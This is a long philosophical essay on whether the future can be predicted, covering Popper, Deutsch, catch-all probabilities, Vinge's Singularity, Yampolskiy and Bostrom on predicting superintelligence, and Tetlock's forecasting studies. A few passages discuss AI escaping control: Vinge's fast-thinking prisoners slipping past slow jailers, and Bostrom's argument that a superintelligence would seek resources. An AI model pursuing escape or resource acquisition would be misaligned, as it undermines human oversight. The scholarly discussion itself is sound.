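Peter Urbach's *Is any of Popper's arguments against historicism valid?* (1978) challenged Popper's whole case, and Lagerspetz's defence came a quarter of a century later. In Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, the philosopher David Gordon objects that people in the future will still know most of the mathematics and science known today, so anyone can predict part of what they will know. Popper's supporters will reply that he meant only knowledge that people will have later but lack today. Gordon agrees that nobody has that knowledge now, but says this is true by definition. It doesn't prove that there will be any such knowledge, or prevent anyone from predicting what people will come to accept.

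He compares Popper to a professor who tells a class before a multiple-choice exam that they won't know some of the answers, because nobody can know the answers they don't know. The professor's reason is true, but a well-prepared student may still get everything right.

Gordon would bet that unforeseen discoveries will affect history, since they always have. He objects only to Popper's claim to have proved this by logic. His objection seems right, but it matters more that he accepts the prediction itself. An argument about finite minds can use the historical evidence for its second premise and lose only the claim to logical certainty.

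His other objection is more damaging. Even if nobody can foresee all the important developments in history, somebody may be able to foresee one of them, and that one might be the end of capitalism. To refute Marx, Popper needs the step discussed earlier, from "not every event can be foreseen" to "this event cannot be foreseen."

A critic who says a future discovery could prevent a predicted event has to argue that such a discovery is reasonably likely, because some discovery might prevent almost any event. A supporter of Popper could reply that nobody today can rule out a discovery that would save capitalism. But nobody can rule out one that would prevent the eclipse of 2500, since people with enough new technology might move the moon. Malthus's forecast was vulnerable because it depended on crop yields and birth rates, which people had strong reasons to change and had changed before.

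McDonough also points out that Popper's premise covers only rational and scientific methods, so the argument does not apply to a writer such as Oswald Spengler, who claimed to grasp the fate of civilisations by intuition. This is correct as a reading of Popper, but it does not give anyone else a reason to trust Spengler's intuitions.

### Prophecy and probability

Popper's argument concerns what people can know, while most forecasters only claim that something is likely. Without having the proof of a conjecture, a mathematician can state it exactly, think it 90% likely to be true, and give a 60% chance that someone will prove it by 2060. MacIntyre's argument doesn't apply either, because everyone involved already has the concept and lacks only the answer.

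The physicist David Deutsch thinks that probabilities don't help us foresee events that depend on future discoveries. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he distinguishes prediction, which draws conclusions about the future from good explanations, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. He counts as prophecy any forecast of something that depends on knowledge people have yet to create. He criticises the astronomer Martin Rees for giving civilisation about an even chance of surviving the twenty-first century. In Russian roulette, Deutsch says, a player knows the possible outcomes and can calculate the odds from how the gun works. But the outcomes for civilisation depend on future ideas, so nobody can list them, let alone say how probable each is. People in 1900, for example, had never thought of the internet, so they could not have judged how likely it was.

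Deutsch is right that Rees's figure is much less well supported than the odds in Russian roulette. It concerns a single event, so nobody can check its calibration. But the line between prediction and prophecy is hard to draw in ordinary cases. A pension fund has to estimate how many of its 30-year-old members will live to 90. The answer depends on sixty years of medical discoveries, so the estimate is prophecy by Deutsch's definition. The fund must still decide how much money to set aside, and any amount is sensible only if certain death rates are reasonably likely. Refusing to estimate would leave its members worse off. The fund can instead use past improvements in life expectancy, allow a wide margin for error and revise the figures every few years.

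Popper's conclusion holds in a weaker form for probabilistic forecasts. Forecasters can give reasonable probabilities to developments they can describe, including some that depend on future discoveries, but not to individual developments they can't describe, any of which might upset the rest of the forecast.

### Could anyone list the possibilities?

The biologist Stuart Kauffman has argued that future possibilities cannot all be listed in advance. *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012), which he wrote with Giuseppe Longo and Maël Montévil, uses the example of a screwdriver, which can turn screws, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or serve as the tip of a fishing spear. Kauffman says that the number of uses is indefinite, that they have no natural order, and that no procedure could list them all. Organs likewise acquire new uses as species evolve. Without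 a full list of what might happen, nobody can assign probabilities across the possibilities. Scientific American has published a similar claim, that we are far more ignorant about some kinds of future development, even in principle, than people commonly suppose.

Taken literally, the claim about listing is too strong. A simple program could print every possible text of up to 1,000 characters. Its output would include a description of every use of a screwdriver that anyone could explain in that space, even uses that need new words, as long as the text also had room to define them. But no computer could finish the list, because with 30 different characters there are about 10^1,477 texts of exactly 1,000 characters. The list also wouldn't help a forecaster, because the program could not separate the good ideas from the nonsense.

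People therefore lack a way to recognise the useful possibilities in advance, which is enough for Kauffman's argument. But probability can still be useful. A hardware company can estimate how many screwdrivers it will sell next year without listing what its customers will do with them. If current physics is right, it can also rule out some uses, such as sending a message faster than light.

### Probability for what nobody has thought of

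Unawareness means lacking the concept of a possibility, which differs from thinking it improbable. A doctor in 1850 had no concept of X-rays and so could not give them any probability, even a low one. People can still know that they are probably unaware of something, and they can reserve some probability for "none of the above", which philosophers call the catch-all.

It is hard to decide how much probability to reserve for outcomes the forecaster hasn't named. Dividing probability equally among the options doesn't work, because the result depends on how the forecaster describes them. With three named outcomes and a catch-all for the rest, the catch-all gets a quarter. If the forecaster merges two of the named outcomes into one, the catch-all gets a third.

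Statisticians can estimate the chance of one kind of novelty. Suppose a naturalist has caught 100 butterflies at random, and 12 of them are the only specimens of their species in the net. A method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, puts the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a species not yet in the net at about 12/100, or 12%. The method works because the next butterfly comes from the same population as the others. Discoveries don't come from a fixed population, because each one changes what people look for next. There is also no agreed way to count ideas as the naturalist counts species.

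To see what a catch-all does to a forecast, imagine someone in 1900 who wants to know how most passengers will cross the Atlantic in 1960. One forecast from that year, according to *The Perils of Prediction*, was that fast electric ships would make the crossing in two days. The imaginary forecaster has never come across the idea of an aeroplane, and gives these probabilities:

| Outcome | Probability |
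| --- | --- |
| Steamships | 50% |
| Electric ships | 25% |
| Airships | 15% |
| Something not yet conceived | 10% |

The first difficulty comes with new evidence. Suppose an airship crosses the ocean safely, and the forecaster thinks this was 80% likely if airships are going to win and 40% likely if either kind of ship is. To update correctly, the forecaster also needs to know how likely the crossing was if the winner is something not yet conceived. Nobody can say, because that depends on what the something is. If x stands for this unknown probability, the new probability for airships is:

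(0.15 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.1x) = 0.12 / (0.42 + 0.1x)

Since x could be anything from 0 to 1, the answer lies between 23% and 29%, and the catch-all could end up between 0 and 19%. The effect on the named outcomes is modest because the catch-all's initial probability was small.

The second difficulty arises when someone describes an aeroplane. The forecaster now has to add a new outcome, but the usual rule for learning from evidence only moves probability among the original outcomes. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø propose in "Reverse Bayesianism" (2013) that the probabilities of the old outcomes should stay in the same ratio to one another. Here the ratio of steamships to electric ships to airships is 10 to 5 to 3. If the forecaster decides to give aeroplanes 20% and to keep 10% for anything else, the remaining 70% splits into about 39% for steamships,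 19% for electric ships and 12% for airships.

This rule can't be right in every case. Aeroplanes compete most directly with airships, since both avoid the sea, so the forecaster might well take most of the 20% from airships and very little from ships. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson use counterexamples to argue that no rule of this kind holds generally, because learning of a new possibility can also be evidence about the old ones.

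Karni and Vierø extended their theory in 2017 to people who suspect that there are outcomes they can't imagine. The extended theory can use a person's choices to represent how strongly they expect such surprises, and it allows this expectation to rise or fall as they discover more. But it applies to people whose choices are consistent, and it doesn't specify how strongly they should expect surprises.

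Often a rough answer is enough. Suppose a harbour company in 1900 is thinking of building a passenger terminal. It will gain £1 million if most people still cross by ship in 1960 and lose £2 million if they don't. Among the three named outcomes, ships have five-sixths of the probability. To be cautious, the company assumes that anything not yet conceived would leave the terminal empty. If it reserves a probability r for that, its expected gain in millions of pounds is:

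(1 − r)(5/6 × 1 − 1/6 × 2) − 2r = 0.5 − 2.5r

With 10% reserved, the terminal has an expected gain of £250,000. The gain falls to zero when r reaches 20%. The directors would build whether the right figure is 5% or 15%, so they only have to decide whether something nobody has thought of is more than 20% likely to replace the ships within sixty years. In 1900, when railways, telephones and motor cars were all less than a century old, a careful director might have thought it was.

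## Whether a less capable mind can predict a more capable one

Minds more capable than any human one may produce some of the ideas that nobody has had yet. In March 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, told a NASA symposium that technology would soon create such minds, an event he called the Singularity. His talk, reprinted with later comments in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), reports that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future" because their most careful extrapolations led to something they could not know.

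Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in an online reference work on AI safety, quotes Vinge's account of meeting this limit in his own work. He had wanted to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

### What the wall consists of

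Vinge did not set out his reasoning step by step, but it seems to be this:

1. Once superhuman minds exist, their decisions will shape what happens.
2. People cannot predict those decisions.
3. So people cannot predict what happens once such minds exist.

Vinge supported the first premise by arguing that a superhuman machine would drive progress itself and would not be humanity's tool "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins, or chimpanzees". To support the second, he distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running faster, from strong superhumanity, a better kind of mind. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach one human insight after a thousand years of thought.

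The second premise is much more plausible for strong superhumanity than for weak superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind does in a day what a human-like mind would do in years, so a forecaster can at least ask what clever people would achieve with more time.

Vinge himself predicted what a more capable mind would achieve without predicting how. Some people hoped to keep superhuman machines safely locked up, and he asked them to imagine being prisoners whose jailers thought a million times more slowly. One day for the jailers would be about 2,700 years for the prisoners, and he thought the prisoners would surely find a way out. That prediction is hard to reconcile with the idea of a completely opaque wall.

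### Speed is a separate question

People often run Vinge's claim together with claims about how fast technology will improve. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings of the term in the literature:

- accelerating change
- technology that improves itself
- an intelligence explosion, in which smarter systems build still smarter ones
- the emergence of superintelligence
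- a prediction horizon, beyond which people cannot foresee the future from what they know now
- a shift to a new form of organisation
- a crisis caused by growing complexity
- the point at which growth begins to slow down
- infinite progress in a finite time

Sandberg lists Vinge under the prediction horizon, though he notes that the 1993 essay uses several of the meanings. The mathematical models he then reviews concern growth, and they show that very fast change can be easy to predict. In one, by the economist Michael Kremer, population grows at a rate proportional to its own square, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the population becomes infinite after 200. That can't happen in reality, but within the model it is easy to calculate that after 199 years the population will be 200 times its original size and will double again in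 six months.

Even slow change can be hard to predict. Superhuman minds might take a century to become influential, and people might still be unable to guess what those minds would do next.

Vinge accepted the separation in 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's claim. Hanson published the thirteen replies, with Vinge's answers, as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Two weeks of open discussion on a mailing list followed. In one post, *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson complained that most people would accept such a transformation as possible over a billion years, and that Vinge's radical claim was that it would probably happen in just a few years. Vinge had called rapid progress "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence.

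### Knowing who will win without knowing how

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the theory of AI safety, accepts much of the second premise but draws a different conclusion from it. His example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not have predicted its exact moves, because they could then have played as well as Deep Blue by making those moves themselves. But they knew it would try to win, and the better it became, the more confident they could be that it would succeed. As a mind becomes more capable, an observer becomes less sure of its actions but more sure of their final result, a combination Arbital calls Vingean uncertainty.

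The formula behind chess ratings puts numbers on this. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, that player's expected score is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. With a gap of 400 points, the higher-rated player's expected score is 1/(1 + 1/10), or about 0.91. It is 0.76 for a gap of 200 points and 0.99 for a gap of 800.

A spectator who could guess each of the stronger player's moves correctly half the time, which would be a good rate, would have about a one in a trillion chance of guessing 40 in a row. The spectator can still forecast the score from the two players' ratings without understanding the moves.

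Arbital uses a thought experiment to show that forecasting each move in a chess game isn't enough to forecast the result. Suppose you assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves in every position. If you have no idea which move it will choose, you can give each of 20 legal moves 5% and be perfectly calibrated. A second program, RandomBlue, chooses its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you should expect to do much better playing against RandomBlue.

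If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something better than anything you saw, so your prospects are worse than you believed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The two forecasts can differ only because you lack the computing power to work through every way the game might continue.

Chess ratings, however, come from earlier games. A new kind of mind in a new kind of contest has no rating, so an observer has to judge its ability in some other way. But in very simple contests, even the moves may be predictable. Many people play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no superintelligence could surprise them by playing better.

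### What the other mind wants

The forecast of 0.91 also assumes that the stronger player is trying to win. Suppose there is an even chance that this player secretly wants to lose, perhaps to please a child. A strong player who wants to lose almost always can, so the expected score falls to about:

½ × 0.91 + ½ × 0 ≈ 0.45

The 400-point advantage has become nearly useless for predicting the score. In general, the probability of an outcome is an average over the goals the other mind might have:

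P(outcome) = P(goal 1) × P(outcome given goal 1) + P(goal 2) × P(outcome given goal 2) + …

A more capable mind is more likely to achieve its goal, but greater ability doesn't change which goal it is likely to have. If an observer has no idea which of two opposite goals a mind has, making the mind more capable lets the observer be more confident that one of the two outcomes will happen, but doesn't help the observer predict which.

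Arbital suggests that observers can sometimes infer a mind's goal from what it has achieved before. They can also draw some conclusions without knowing the goal. If explorers found a huge alien machine with superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently and that the machine's builders were very intelligent, even if they didn't know what the electricity was for.

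The philosopher Nick Bostrom later argued that many different final goals would lead a superintelligence to the same intermediate ones, which he called the instrumental convergence thesis. For example, it would probably try to acquire resources, because they are useful for almost anything. Pacific Standard's *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All* objects that this kind of argument reaches grand conclusions without empirical evidence. That is a fair reason not to be certain, although the claim that resources help with most goals needs little experimental support. The argument also assumes that a superintelligence would pursue any goal as single-mindedly as Deep Blue pursued checkmate, which is more doubtful.

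Knowing a mind's goal justifies confidence in the outcome only if the goal is achievable. Deep Blue could not have won from a hopeless position, and chaos would still limit the foresight of a superintelligence that wanted to know the exact weather a year ahead.

### A proof that people cannot predict a superintelligence

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has tried to turn the second premise into a theorem. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. His proof is short:

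1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then the person can make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person. So the supposition is false.

*Event Horizon Thesis* (2012), a wiki entry by the LessWrong user steven0461, gives much the same argument for the view that the results of superintelligence will be unpredictable in a way that those of other technologies are not.

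Most of the difficulty is that "the decisions" could mean all of a superintelligence's decisions or only some of them. To match a superintelligence, a person would have to predict all its decisions, or at least all the difficult ones. So the proof shows only that nobody can predict every decision, and it leaves open whether somebody can predict a given one. If a beginner leaves a queen undefended for no good reason, nearly every spectator can predict that a grandmaster will take it, but predicting that move doesn't make them grandmasters.

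Step 3 also assumes the person makes the predictions unaided. Anyone with a second copy of a chess program, running with the same settings and no randomness, can predict every move the first copy will make. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* allows for this by saying programmers give up their ability to predict the moves "without machine aid". Yampolskiy could answer that the person and the second computer together are as capable as the first computer. But then the proof doesn't rule out forecasts people make with the help of machines. It also doesn't rule out predicting a superintelligence that truthfully announces its plans, since the listener needs no special intelligence to do that.

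The argument doesn't rule out forecasts of outcomes. Step 2 works because someone who knows Deep Blue's next move can play it, but someone who knows only that Deep Blue will win still doesn't know which move to play. The argument doesn't rule out probabilistic forecasts either, since a person who gives a move a 30% chance hasn't found the best move. Yampolskiy accepts both limits, saying that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible and that people can typically predict an intelligent system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps.

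He also offers a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the system it predicts. This is doubtful even in chess, where a beginner's blunders can surprise a master more than another master's good moves do. In noughts and crosses, no opponent, however intelligent, can surprise a player who knows perfect play.

Yampolskiy concludes from unpredictability that completely safe AI is impossible, though people can still make AI safer. He may be right, but unpredictability alone doesn't prove it, because people can be sure that a system will never do something without knowing what it will do. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they could make sure that every move was legal by having the program choose only from a list of legal moves. This is harder outside chess because nobody has a complete list of harmful actions,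 and that is as much because people lack the necessary concepts as because the system is more intelligent than they are.

### Bostrom's tracks

Bostrom's contribution to the 1998 exchange also rejected the second premise. He pointed out that total unpredictability is a very strong claim, because it means that people know little about the world after the Singularity and could never find out more beforehand. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to steer towards a good outcome, because they could not tell which present actions would help.

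Nobody can consistently believe in total unpredictability and also recommend precautions. This objection applies to Vinge, who wrote that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions" and can make better outcomes more likely. Total unpredictability could still be true, in which case nobody can steer toward better outcomes.

Bostrom made a broader version of the point in a later essay, *The Future of Humanity*. Crow and Sarewitz had argued that preparing for the future requires things such as an ability to learn from experience and healthy institutions, not accurate prediction. Bostrom replied that learning from experience is useful only if people can correctly predict that past lessons will apply.

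He also gave examples of what people might predict, several of which Yampolskiy quotes. A superintelligence would probably start to colonise space, spreading outwards in a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were many independent, competing agents, economic reasoning would predict some of their behaviour. His most ambitious suggestion was that people could predict the state in which the world would eventually settle:

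1. People will create the first superintelligence, and unless they make a serious mistake, it will have their values.
2. It will not give up its most fundamental values.
3. Advanced technology will give it great power to make the world match those values.
4. So the world will gradually approach the state that contains as much as possible of whatever it values.

Bostrom thought only a fairly small number of values were likely to be common among the most influential people at the time. Each would lead to its own final state, which he called an attractor. He named this the track hypothesis because once events were on a track, they would continue to its end.

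This applies the reasoning about Deep Blue to the whole world, with the superintelligence's values in place of checkmate. A forecaster needs to know those values but none of the steps the superintelligence will take. Suppose someone is certain that a superintelligence will get what it wants, and gives a 60% chance to one set of values, 30% to another and 10% to some other set. The chance that the world ends up the way the first set favors is then also 60%, however powerful the machine is.

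That last 10% should be larger for several reasons. The forecaster has to know who will be influential when the machine is built, what they will value, and whether they will manage to give the machine those values. Bostrom himself said that a superintelligence could in principle have the sole purpose of turning the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to see why anyone would build such a machine. If a mistake could produce values that nobody intended, the list of possible final states is no longer short. If several powerful minds have different values, the result might be a compromise or a war, neither of which would be the best state by anyone's standards.

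His prediction about space depends less on knowing the mind's values, because extra matter and energy are useful for many purposes. But a mind that wanted to leave the rest of the universe untouched would not expand into it.

Bostrom acknowledged that even someone who knew the machine's values might not know much about the world it would produce. If the machine wanted to maximise pleasure, it could be very hard to work out which arrangement of matter contains the most, and no one today could imagine what those pleasures would feel like. He compared this to a goldfish's difficulty in understanding people, but thought that humans could still make useful predictions about many aspects of such a world.

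### Goldfish and general reasoners

Vinge suggested that superhuman minds would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem to have no capacity for abstract thought, not because they are too far below us in intelligence. Humans have language, can reason about things very unlike themselves, and already know a good deal about minds in general. He added that groups of people understand things and run systems that no single person could.

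Hanson therefore expected people to understand much about minds more capable than their own. They might need new concepts, but he saw little reason to think that they couldn't develop these themselves or have them explained. Vinge thought there was a point beyond which people couldn't foresee the future, but Hanson thought uncertainty would grow gradually, as it usually does, the further ahead they looked.

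Like Bostrom, Hanson rejects the second premise in its absolute form, but his reply depends on the idea that a general reasoner can understand any other mind in outline, not on knowing what that mind wants. That idea seems plausible, but understanding a mind in outline doesn't always lead to a prediction in time. An old home computer can in principle run a modern chess program, given enough memory, but if each move takes it a century, it will never predict one during a match. Hanson's point about new concepts has a similar limit. If a superhuman mind could explain its ideas to people, they would understand them only after the explanation, which a forecaster today doesn't have.

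The physicist Michael Nielsen, another contributor, disputed both premises. He argued against the second that a future is unpredictable only if people can't judge any possibility to be more likely than another, and that physics already lets them rule some out. His objection to the first was more unusual. He argued that very intelligent beings may not want to control everything people care about, and gave the example of Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. He added that humans and bacteria both have some claim to dominate the earth, because they mostly want different things from it. Vinge found the comparison with bacteria especially interesting and agreed that superhumans might prefer to live elsewhere, but he worried that some lesser superhumans might stay.

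Nielsen's doubt matters because the first premise, like Popper's, has to hold for each event. Superhuman minds are far more likely to affect an election in 2060 than an eclipse in 2500.

### Vinge's answer

Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He defended what he called a mild form of his claim, that progress in a superhuman world would differ in kind from past progress and be harder to know about. His intuition still favoured the strong version, but over the previous five or ten years he had found Hanson's more level-headed view increasingly plausible.

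He could picture such a mind partly because its conscious part might not be much deeper than a human's. Most of what happens in a human mind is unconscious, and a superhuman might resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition, whose decisions draw on vast amounts of information processed unconsciously. People might then understand its decisions the way they understand those of the head of a large company, without following all the work behind them.

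Vinge began his answers by reducing his position to two points, which he repeated in a post to the mailing list, *Singularity: Vinge responds* (1998). He argued that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that its existence would lead to forms of progress that were "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He added in the post that this left completely open what form the world would take afterwards.

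The weaker claim is much easier to defend, but it doesn't support the original conclusion. If people can predict the decisions of superhuman minds less well than those of past inventors, then forecasts of a world shaped by such minds should only be less confident. In the earlier example of Atlantic travel, this would be a reason to assign a probability of more than 10% to something not yet conceived, but not to abandon the predictions that make up the other 90%.

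The point at which prediction fails also depends on who is predicting. Bostrom (1997), in *Re: Black Goo*, observed that if the Singularity is the point beyond which prediction becomes meaningless, it would not occur for anyone who could make a meaningful prediction about what came after. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity: Vinge on "horizon" v "singularity"*, partly agreed. He accepted that a person who became superhuman would see the change more as a horizon, which moves back as one approaches it. He kept the word "singularity" for everyone else because he expected the change to be about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and doubted that ordinary humans were flexible enough to cope with it.

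## How accuracy falls with distance in measured forecasts

Hanson expected uncertainty to grow gradually as people looked further ahead. For human affairs, researchers can test this by collecting forecasts and later scoring them against what happened. They have often done this for forecasts a few months ahead, less often for forecasts a few years ahead, and hardly ever for anything longer.

### Scoring a forecast

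Most of this research uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged across all questions. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

Suppose Ana and Ben each answer three questions about the coming year, and only the first event happens:

| Event | Outcome | Ana's forecast | Ana's penalty | Ben's forecast | Ben's penalty |
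| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The government falls | 1 | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| The central bank cuts rates | 0 | 10% | 0.01 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Two neighbours go to war | 0 | 80% | 0.64 | 40% | 0.16 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.22** | | **0.11** |

Ana was closer than Ben on two of the three questions, but her one confident mistake added more to her penalty than all of Ben's errors added to his. Squaring the errors also rewards honesty, because someone who thinks an event is 70% likely should expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

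A score means little without knowing how hard the questions were, so researchers compare it with the score of a forecast that ignores the details of each question. One in three of the events here happened, so a forecaster who gave every event a one-third chance would have scored 0.222. Compared with that score, Ben's error was about half as large and Ana's was 1% smaller. The comparison matters most for rare events, because if only 5% of the events happen, a forecaster can get an excellent-looking score of 0.05 by always saying 0%.

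The Brier score also splits into three parts:

Brier score = b(1 − b) + calibration error − resolution

Here b is the base rate, the share of the events that happened. Calibration error is the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and resolution measures how well the forecaster separates the events that happen from those that don't. A forecaster who always states the base rate, such as 50% for every coin toss, has perfect calibration but no resolution.

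### Experts and superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the first large test of political experts and reported it in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and that the experts divided ten points among the outcomes.

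Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, say that experts did better than the draw with dart-throwing chimpanzees that many people remember. The experts beat chance, but they struggled to beat experts from other fields or simple extrapolation of base rates for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. The questions were about outcomes one, three or five years ahead. Accuracy fell with distance for specialists and outsiders alike, at a rate that depended on the region, the period and the subject.

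Tetlock and Barbara Mellers later led the winning team in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes hundreds of questions, most of them about events more than a month but less than a year ahead. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable probability lay between 10% and 90%, so nobody could score well by dismissing absurd possibilities.

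After the first year, the team put its top 2% of forecasters into elite groups of "superforecasters", which did significantly better than all the others, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) report in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* that the superforecasters' scores didn't fall back towards the average in either of the next two years, as they should have if the first year's results had been luck. They also found, according to the Hindustan Times, that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

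Skill therefore let forecasters see five times as far ahead, but only ten months instead of two. Because the questions all ended within a year, they can't show whether the same factor would apply over decades.

A more recent test covers about three years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works, asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term risks to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

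### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

Tetlock had also asked a few people to forecast much further ahead. In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries would declare itself a nuclear power, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he put similar questions to 34 forecasters, who also judged the chances of forty possible secessions and border changes. Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers in 2022.

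They chose borders and nuclear weapons because both change slowly, which gave the forecasters a fair chance. People counted as experts if they had worked or published on the subject, which four had on nuclear proliferation in 1988 and eleven in 1997. Nine of the 1997 group were experts on borders. The Brier scores were:

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
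| Nuclear weapons: non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Borders: non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The base-rate forecasts use the true frequency of change in the years that followed. Nobody could have known this in 1988 or 1997, so the comparison puts the human forecasters at a disadvantage. Experts still beat the base rate overall on both subjects. They also clearly beat the non-experts on nuclear weapons, but did no better than them on borders.

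Everyone's error grew with distance, partly because more happens in 25 years than in five, which raises the error of the base-rate forecast too. The share of the base-rate error that forecasters removed is a better measure of foresight, and it also declined on both topics. On these rounded figures, the nuclear experts removed about two-thirds of that error at ten years and about half at 25. On borders, both groups removed about a third at five and ten years but only about a tenth at 25.

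A later commentary, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), measures only how well the forecasters distinguished events that happened from events that didn't. Given a random pair of forecasts, one about each kind of event, the nuclear experts had assigned the higher probability to the event that happened about 98% of the time at five years and 97% at 25. Non-experts fell from 93% to 89%. On borders, the figure fell from 86% to 75%.

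The same commentary takes up Daniel Treisman's suggestion that the difference lies in how regular the causes are. A country needs particular technology and strong political reasons to build a bomb, and an expert can check for both, but borders change in too many different ways for such a check. The experts gave Pakistan, North Korea and India each a 71% to 75% chance of declaring themselves nuclear powers within 25 years, and all three did. Non-experts gave them just over 50%. The experts were also less worried than the non-experts about Taiwan, Japan and Saudi Arabia, though they gave Iran 52%, slightly more than the non-experts did.

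This is the best available evidence of skill at forecasting 25 years ahead, but it is thin. The nuclear result depends on three countries, two of which count twice because Tetlock asked about them in both years. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also concede that they picked easy subjects in a fairly calm period.

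Whether experts score better than non-experts can depend on a single event. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the non-experts put it at 13%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. If someone had, the experts would have scored worse, and it would have been hard to argue that the non-experts had just been lucky. Since we can observe only one outcome, we can't tell whether 5% was too high or too low.

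Some of the error at long range came from arithmetic. If the chance of an event is f in each period, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

A steady risk of 10% every five years becomes 41% over 25 years. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their estimates by less than the formula requires, and the nuclear experts came closest. The formula assumes that the risk stays constant, which a forecaster may have good reason to doubt.

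Tetlock and colleagues also fitted curves to the scores and extrapolated them. On these curves, forecasts about borders become no better than always saying 50% shortly after 50 years, while the nuclear experts' forecasts are still better than that after a century. Each curve is fitted to only three horizons, and 50% is a low bar for rare events, since always saying 0% would also beat it.

### Why so few long forecasts have scores

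Long-range forecasts are rarely tested because the results take so long to arrive. Few researchers will start an experiment that ends after they retire, and few gamblers will tie up money for fifty years. Tetlock and colleagues say they asked the 25-year questions only sporadically because few people expected to find any skill that far ahead.

Old forecasts made outside experiments could fill the gap, but they are hard to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives the example of a 1975 forecast that a satellite system would relay data "at gigabit rates" by 2000. It is unclear whether a brief peak of one gigabit per second would count. A much clearer forecast from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the true figure was about 6.1 billion. But it gave no probability or range, so it has no Brier score, and we can't tell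 whether the 4% error was within what the forecaster expected.

Even a precise forecast can become impossible to check. Open Philanthropy notes that by the time a forecast comes due, a government agency may have stopped reliably measuring the quantity in question. The forecasts that people can still score are therefore an unusual sample, which probably over-represents quantities that societies still care about and measure in the same way.

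### Is there a ceiling that skill cannot lift?

Forecasters may do badly because they lack skill, because they lack data, or because the event is impossible to foresee from any data that people could collect. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by giving many skilled teams the same rich data.

The largest attempt is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. An American study had followed several thousand families from a child's birth and recorded thousands of facts about each. The organisers gave 160 teams the data up to age nine and asked them to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades, whether the family had suffered material hardship and whether it had faced eviction. The teams could use any method, and many used machine learning.

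The organisers measured success by the share of the error that a model removed, compared with always predicting the average. This is the same comparison as Ben's with the base rate. The best models removed about 20% of the error for grades and hardship and about 5% for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. The teams tended to mispredict the same families, whatever methods they used.

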